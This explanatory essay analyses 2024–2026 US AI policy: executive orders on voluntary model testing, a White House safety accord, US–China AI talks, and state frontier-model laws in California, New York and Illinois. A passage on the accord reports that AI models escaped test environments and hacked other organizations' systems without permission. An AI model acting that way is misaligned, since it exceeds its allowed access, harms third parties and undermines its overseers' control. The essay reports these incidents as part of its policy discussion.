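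Trump also answered that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This is largely true. Prosecutors can charge people who use AI for fraud or hacking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety. The Commerce Department controls exports. Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing bad or potentially bad things, and named Amodei as an example.

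Most of these powers apply after someone has broken a law or suffered harm. None clearly requires a developer to tell the government, before release, that its model can help build a weapon. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require such disclosure, but many Republicans argued that the act did not authorize this. If they were right, existing law has a gap before release, when early warning matters most. Otherwise, Trump gave up the kind of power he now cites. The administration has also restrained some of the powers it kept. The action plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure that they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

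The administration can reply that it gets the information voluntarily, through CAISI's testing agreements and, from 29 September 2026, an accord with leading companies. That works as long as the companies cooperate. A developer with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer, and a legal duty would matter most for that developer.

### "Slow yourselves down"

Sacks says the laboratory heads who want a slower pace should slow themselves down. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can do this, if they believe the frontier is moving too fast, without having Washington force their competitors to do the same. Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the argument on NBC's *Meet the Press* and rejected an emergency moratorium, but he left more room for legislation than Sacks did. Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and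 the laboratory heads to meet as soon as possible to work out a common approach.

Whether a company will take Sacks's advice depends on what it loses by slowing down alone. Suppose two hypothetical firms, A and B, each earn 5 if both move at the same speed. If one races while the other slows, the racing firm takes 3 from its rival. Each firm that races also imposes an expected harm on both firms, through accidents, lawsuits or lost public trust. The table shows the results for a small harm and a large one, with A's result listed first.

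| What the firms do | Each racing firm costs both firms 1 | Each racing firm costs both firms 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A races, B slows down | 7, 1 | 4, −2 |
| A slows down, B races | 1, 7 | −2, 4 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | −3, −3 |

When the harm is 1, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B slows down, and 3 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Advice to slow down does not solve it, because a firm that slows down alone falls from 3 to 1.

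When the harm is 4, A does better by slowing down no matter what B does, so Sacks is right that the firms need no law. The better choice switches from racing to slowing down at a harm of 3, the amount a firm can win from its rival, or avoid losing to it, by racing. A firm that expects its own racing to harm it by more than that will slow down out of self-interest.

The table counts only the firms' own losses. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1 for each firm and 100 for the public, the firms would still race. A penalty above 2 for racing would change their decision, which is the economic case for a binding rule.

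Sacks's case is stronger if the firms compete for many rounds and can watch each other. In the small-harm example, a firm that races while its rival holds back gets 7 instead of 5 in that round. If its rival then races too, the firm gets 3 instead of 5 in every later round, so a patient firm would hold back. But this works only if each firm knows what the other is training and an early lead doesn't decide the contest permanently. If Trump's reason for racing China, that "whoever wins AI wins," is also true of companies, there may be no later round in which to retaliate, which is a reason to doubt that companies will follow Sacks's advice.

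The laboratories' actions in September 2026 give Sacks some support. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also slowed development at his company, although no law required either to do so. Both still described strong pressure to keep going. Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News reported that executives gave competition with Chinese firms as a key reason for their urgency. A joint agreement might hold better than separate promises, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Even a private solution may therefore need some government help.

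A federal law could solve the dilemma for two American firms, but it would not bind a third firm in China. That is the administration's best reply to the economic case for a rule, and the strength of the reply depends on whether China would accept any restraint itself.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in autumn 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

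Both governments published written outcomes after the September visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely except in what they call the technology. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", but *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout.

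The written commitments are modest, and neither text limits what a country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts thought such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

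Trump sounded less cooperative in person. On the day China published its list, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." The remark suggests that he saw little to gain from closer cooperation while America was ahead. It is still consistent with the written outcomes, since two countries can warn each other about an accident without sharing technology.

Officials' statements after the Shenzhen meeting went further than what China published. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence". In the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" military actions and operations. The broad version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrow one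 might cover only the decision to launch an attack.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, and contrasts his approach with Xi's.

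The talks support the administration's view of China in one respect. In Washington and again in Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI, but no published text commits China to slowing a laboratory or letting anyone inspect one. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but would find it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because of the value they place on AI for global competition.

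It is less clear that China would refuse a fair offer. There is no published record of Washington proposing equal limits, so the talks did not reveal how Beijing would respond. Bessent also said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race would not affect it. If he is right, the two countries can accept at least some restraints together without either falling behind, and the administration cannot reject every rule by arguing that only America would obey it.

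### Disagreements among Trump's allies

Moments before Trump's post about guardrails, Vance told reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be "a consensus between both Congress and the administration". He did not endorse a particular rule, and the remark is compatible with his Paris speech attacking excessive regulation. But he was discussing how to regulate AI, while Trump denied that it needed any control besides the president.

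Officials have also differed over how to keep America's lead. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips, but in November he played them down and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. Both men want the United States to stay ahead of China, so their dispute doesn't weaken the administration's main argument.

Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, questioned the argument itself. Rogers is a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, so he takes China seriously. He wanted slower development so that government could catch up, whereas Sacks and Johnson would let companies set the pace. He was also running in a swing state as public unease about AI grew, which gave him a political reason to keep some distance from Trump on the subject.

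These disagreements had little effect on federal law in 2026. Basu thought lobbying and political pressure might make narrow bipartisan measures possible, but any meaningful regulation would still have to survive Trump's veto.

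## Voluntary testing and the White House accord of 2026

In spring 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent a year arguing against new safety rules, prepared to ask AI companies for early access to their most powerful models, mainly because it was concerned about hacking. A model that can find software flaws helps owners repair them, but it can also help criminals break in before the flaws are fixed. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order Trump eventually signed as an attempt to encourage innovation while addressing fears about AI and cybersecurity.

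Trump's officials probably found it easier to act on the danger of hacking than on that of an AI takeover. They had already named cyberattacks among the "demonstrable risks" that CAISI should study, and government networks were likely targets. Early access to a model could also help American companies defend themselves, so officials could describe testing as a service to industry.

Trump's allies still disagreed about the order. He was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Lennett recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump signed the final order on 2 June without a public ceremony. Defense One reported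 that the requested period of access to new models was 90 days in an earlier draft and about a month in the final order. Lennett nevertheless found the final order nearly identical to the one Trump had shelved in May, so the delay seems to have changed little else.

### How the review works

Biden's order used a computation threshold to decide which developers had to report. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking skill. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spy agency, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

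This test can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a computation threshold would miss. It does not measure other dangers. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside Trump's definition, although it could have met Biden's. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also cannot judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

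A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. A partner might be a bank or a power company, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

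The 30 days therefore run before the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public release. If the developer gave partners the model a day before everyone else, the government would still have about a month, but the partners would have almost no time to repair anything. The order sets no minimum for either period.

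The Treasury, the Department of War (Trump's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. The Department of War works through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department and several White House officials have advisory roles.

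None of these agencies can use the order to make a developer submit a model or delay a release. Officials also cannot treat the section on model access as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only the authority they can derive from the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Much of the rest of the order instructs federal agencies. CISA must issue directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, and must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

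Trump opened the order by praising his own removal of Biden's "bureaucratic constraints". Two lawyers, Austin and Barsky (2026), called the order a notable shift for an administration that had favored a nearly hands-off approach, in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*. Both descriptions are fair, since the order gave the government a larger role in testing without imposing new legal duties on developers.

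### The framework and the first reviews

The administration finished the testing framework almost on time. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was finished and said officials would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished.

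Secrecy makes sense for the hacking benchmark, because published test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on which agency receives a model, how officials protect it and what they do when a test goes badly. Publishing those rules would inform companies and voters without revealing hacking methods.

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported in October that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through the government's reviews anyway, and that the Commerce Department managed the process. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among the leading companies.

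The fact that these three companies took part is good evidence that a voluntary review can attract the developers whose participation matters most. It does not show that a review has led any of them to change a model, or that they would keep taking part if the government asked for a costly delay.

### The accord of 29 September

By late September, company disclosures had made the fear of AI hacking more concrete. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had also reported that models had reached beyond their test environments.

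On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports. The leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" with him: Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control and audit, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

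1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
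4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer starts during training, which is sensible because a model can do harm before its release, and several recent incidents happened during testing. The fourth layer could stop executives from hiding a warning, since the auditor would report to directors as well as managers.

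The third layer is a limited check because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to block 80% of requests for help with chemical weapons, and the auditor finds that it does, the filter can get a clean report even if letting through the other 20% is dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the assessor would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

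The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps even if no law required them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

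Trump's comparison of the accord to a constitution fits least well, because courts can enforce a constitution but the accord creates no legal duty for them to enforce. Sacks was right that the companies had accepted responsibility in writing, but they had not yet shown that they would act on it. The sentence about future laws leaves room for the further steps Amodei wanted but doesn't commit anyone to proposing them.

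### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". The change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but not to existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Trump also called on Congress to write the new name into law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

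The new name could cause confusion in a statute, though it does not change how safe any model is. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. If federal law used almost the same word for every AI system, including a simple chatbot, the drafters of a ban would have to define their target carefully. Voters who heard that the government was promoting "Super Intelligence" while some senators wanted to ban superintelligence could also easily misunderstand both policies.

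### The task force and its deadlines

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the administration's work. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the FTC chairman as its other leader. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. That period would end on 12 February 2027.

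Its first request was for a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The administration was examining "model control" within weeks of Trump calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, though the subject also covers the kind of unauthorized access that companies had reported.

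The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- **By 31 December 2026:** Each company will have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor, and will have announced when it expects to introduce its technical controls.
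- **By 31 January 2027:** Each company will have set itself minimum standards for those controls. It will also try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check whether it is following the accord.

These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had tested a single control. The board committees may also have little to review at first, because the minimum standards are due on the same day as their meetings. The companies only "aim" to hold those meetings.

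### What changed between 2023 and 2026

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the June order as completing a circle that began when Trump revoked Biden's order. The comparison below only partly supports that view.

| Measure | Who is covered | What triggers it | Who sees the results | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Seven companies at first, later 15 | A company's decision to sign, then the release of a new model | The company, which promises to share information about risks | No set penalty |
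| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Any developer or cluster owner above the thresholds | Computation, usually 10²⁶ operations for a model | The Commerce Department | Possible penalties under the Defense Production Act, though officials never settled how they would apply |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | A high score on a classified test of hacking skill | Federal agencies | None, because a developer may decline |
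| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | Training or deploying a frontier model | The company's own managers and board committee | No set penalty |

In January 2025, Trump reversed Biden's policy of requiring AI developers to report, and nothing he signed in 2026 restored it. The 2026 measures apply only to companies that agree to take part.

The government's access to information has changed more. Biden required developers to report the results of their own tests, but Trump's framework lets agencies examine the model itself. A cooperative company may therefore show the government more under Trump than Biden's order required, but a company can also choose to show it nothing. Biden never required government testers to examine a model before release, a difference PPC Land overlooks when it claims that Trump revived a review he had abolished.

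The accord most resembles the promises Biden obtained in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made both sets of commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six companies in the 2026 accord. The accord is more specific about who checks the work, and the December timetable sets dates. It is also narrower, because its four layers concentrate on dangerous capabilities and models that act in unintended ways, while the 2023 promises covered discrimination, privacy and the protection of children.

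Trump's officials already favored voluntary testing by CAISI in 2025, and hacking gave them a reason to expand it and bring in the NSA. They moved closer to Biden's view that the government should know what frontier models can do, but they still reject his view that developers should be required to share that information.

### Is self-policing enough?

Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who directs the federal personnel office, is a vice chair of the task force and has made its clearest case against legislation. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory system on it. The short history of AI policy partly supports him. Biden's 2023 order relied mainly on computation, but by 2026 the government preferred to test one ability directly. A statute that fixed the first method in detail could have made the second harder to adopt.

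Congress could, however, require developers to submit models for testing and let an agency update the benchmark, as the NSA can do now. Kupor's argument therefore works best against detailed technical rules and is a weak objection to a short law that makes participation compulsory.

Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to boards can rival traditional government oversight because of their consequences under securities law. This is plausible because once an auditor has warned a board in writing that a control does not work, the directors can no longer deny knowing about it. If the company then tells investors that the control works, the investors may be able to sue for fraud. The threat of a lawsuit could influence executives who care little about a moral promise.

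But securities law protects investors from false or incomplete information; it does not require a company to build a safe model. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its public share offering warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid the danger, but it does not protect people who own no shares.

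The FTC could also enforce the companies' promises through its power to punish deception. A company that advertised an independent audit and never hired an auditor would be an obvious target. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the task force, so he will know what the companies promised. He would have a weaker case against a company that kept its promises to the letter but set itself low standards.

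Voluntary measures are faster than legislation. The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines just over nine weeks after signing it, while Congress had not passed a law on frontier models three years after Biden's order. A developer may also speak more openly to officials who cannot block its product. These are good reasons to use voluntary testing while Congress debates, but they are not enough to justify keeping it as the only safeguard.

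Events at OpenAI show why some people want more than the accord. On the day Brockman signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If that account is right, executives could also ignore warnings from the internal team the accord calls for. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to prevent this, and they would be a real improvement if the directors were willing to overrule the chief executive.

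That depends partly on the auditor's independence. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no qualifications. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board to set standards for auditors of public companies and inspect their work. The FRONTIER Act would bring AI auditing closer to that model by having the government license the assessors.

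The accord also does little about the competitive pressure that discourages a company from slowing down alone. The signatories' regular meetings could help them agree on standards. But each company's audit report goes to its own board, so Google's directors, for example, will not learn from the accord whether OpenAI's controls failed.

A modest law could fix some of these problems without telling companies how to build their models. It could require every frontier developer to hire a qualified auditor and send the findings to CAISI. Kupor's warning about obsolete rules would barely apply, because companies would still design their own controls. Trump's officials could still object that a small duty tends to grow, but six companies have already promised to hire an auditor, and for them the law would add only the duty to share one report.

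## Who supported and opposed the state AI safety bills

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December 2026, but California, New York and Illinois had. Democratic governors signed all three laws, but the voting and lobbying on state bills were less clearly divided by party. The clearest example is SB 1047, which California's Democratic legislature passed in August 2024. Elon Musk supported it six weeks after endorsing Trump. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

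### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

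Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and a way to promptly shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

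If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages.

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what the large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That fairly described the testing and the safety plans, but no company had promised to pay damages or to let a court decide whether its model was too risky to release. Those parts of the bill drew most of the opposition.

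### Why Democrats split over it

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists four sponsors for the bill, all Democrats. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (the bill's full name). FastDemocracy's Assembly roll call lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48. Democrats held about 60 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least a dozen of them must have voted against the bill or not voted.

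Democrats in Congress opposed the bill more openly. Eight House members from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it if it reached him. Lofgren objected that it focused on hypothetical existential dangers and neglected harms such as misinformation, discrimination and job loss. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said that many in Congress agreed. OpenAI also opposed it and argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. After Wiener accepted several amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

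Musk said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had argued for more than 20 years that governments should regulate AI as they do any product that could endanger the public. The bill would have applied to his own company, xAI, once it trained a large enough model. It would also have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, so his support may have been partly self-interested. But it was consistent with what he had said about AI since long before he owned an AI company.

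Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted the rules to take account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

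Newsom had identified a gap in the bill. A state agency could change the computing threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million minimum cost, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that. This was a good reason to cover more models, but a weaker reason for a veto that left the largest ones without any of the bill's duties.

These Democrats could oppose SB 1047 without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. Lofgren put other harms first, Newsom disliked the bill's method, and several members of Congress thought Congress should handle the issue. The interests of local industry probably mattered too, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since Wiener, who wrote the bill, and Pelosi, who opposed it, both represented San Francisco.

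### Liability, open models and small firms

The dispute over liability was partly about what the bill required. The final text of SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care," but Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a law firm's summary, describes the bill as imposing strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm however careful it had been. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A company that did well on all four would have had a strong defense. The bill gave the attorney general, not private citizens, the power to claim damages.

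The better objection was that nobody knew in 2024 what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. There were few agreed tests and no court decisions, so a company might learn the standard only after a disaster. Supporters could reply that negligence law treats every new product this way, and that the uncertainty gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum. But the uncertainty also gives them a reason to delay a useful product or to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

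Open models raised a different problem, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. The shutdown duty allowed for this by covering only the copies the developer controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. If a company published a $200 million model and a criminal gang removed the model's safeguards and used it to attack a power grid, the attorney general could ask why the company's tests had not covered that possibility.

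Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work Pelosi cited, feared that the bill would lead companies to keep their models closed, depriving universities and startups of tools they depend on. The bill's supporters argued that companies should test models thoroughly before publishing them because they cannot take them back afterward. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that merely repeated a chemistry textbook. How much open research the bill would have discouraged therefore depended on how dangerous the next generation of open models turned out to be, which neither side could know.

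The claim that SB 1047 would burden small firms directly was mostly wrong. A startup that spent $5 million training its own model, or $1 million adapting someone else's, would have had no duties as a developer. As computing became cheaper, more models would also have fallen below the bill's $100 million minimum. The critics had a point about indirect effects, since many startups build on models that larger companies publish for free. If Meta had stopped publishing its models because of the bill, those startups would have lost a valuable resource even though the bill didn't regulate them.

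### Which objections SB 53 met

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but mainly required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. It also protected employees who raised concerns and set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for research.

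SB 53 addressed the objection about liability by dropping both the claim for damages and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A large developer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The act does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or hold them responsible for modified copies, which removed most of the objection about open models. Smaller firms, as defined by the revenue test, are exempt from the safety plan but must still publish a basic report if they train a frontier model.

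The new law, SB 53, did not resolve Newsom's objection to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. It still selects models by the computation used to train them, so it does not cover a small model in a hospital or a power station. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that the severity of SB 1047's duties had bothered him at least as much. SB 53 also did not satisfy those who wanted Congress to act first. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom treated the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework" as a reason for California to go ahead.

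Critics on the other side thought that Wiener had conceded too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers made late amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

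A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The fine alone will not deter a large laboratory. The law's deterrent effect depends more on publicity and on the risk that a company's published plan becomes evidence against it in another lawsuit.

### New York's RAISE Act and Hochul's conditions

New York lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The original bill was closer to SB 1047. According to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, the bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. It also required them to report incidents within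 72 hours. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as under SB 1047 for a $100 million model.

This stricter bill won more Republican support than SB 1047 had. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, cosponsored it, and the state Senate passed it 58 to 1. Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for it.

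The bill met more resistance from Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat. She proposed to scale it back after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). She signed it on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Mondaq cites reports that she wanted a flat fine of $1 million.

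Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the original law with one modeled on SB 53. It has the same revenue test and the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul had a point about specificity, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to apply to a technology with so little history. But the amendments could have defined the ban on risky releases more precisely instead of deleting it.

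Bores and Gounardes did keep some rules that are stricter than California's. Developers still have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can write further rules. These developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a license, but the statement only covers matters such as who owns the company and whom officials should call, and the office does not assess the model's safety before accepting it.

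Lawmakers argued in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them gave enough information. Wiener had made almost the same argument for SB 1047, and it fits the RAISE Act better because the amended act requires little beyond what the companies had already said they would do. Bores later ran for Congress, and a super PAC with money from the AI industry spent against him.

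### Illinois and the Republican votes for a frontier law

Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Given the number of Democrats in each chamber, at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted for it. The Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, cosponsored it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes.

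The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The company must send the auditor's report to the state and publish a redacted version within 30 days, whereas under the White House accord the auditor reports to the company's managers and directors. The Illinois auditor will check whether the company has complied with the act, so a company with a weak safety plan could still pass. But outsiders will be able to read both the plan and the audit.

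| Bill | Who is covered | Strictest duty | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for firms above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
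| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Developers that spent more than $100 million on computing | Do not deploy a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
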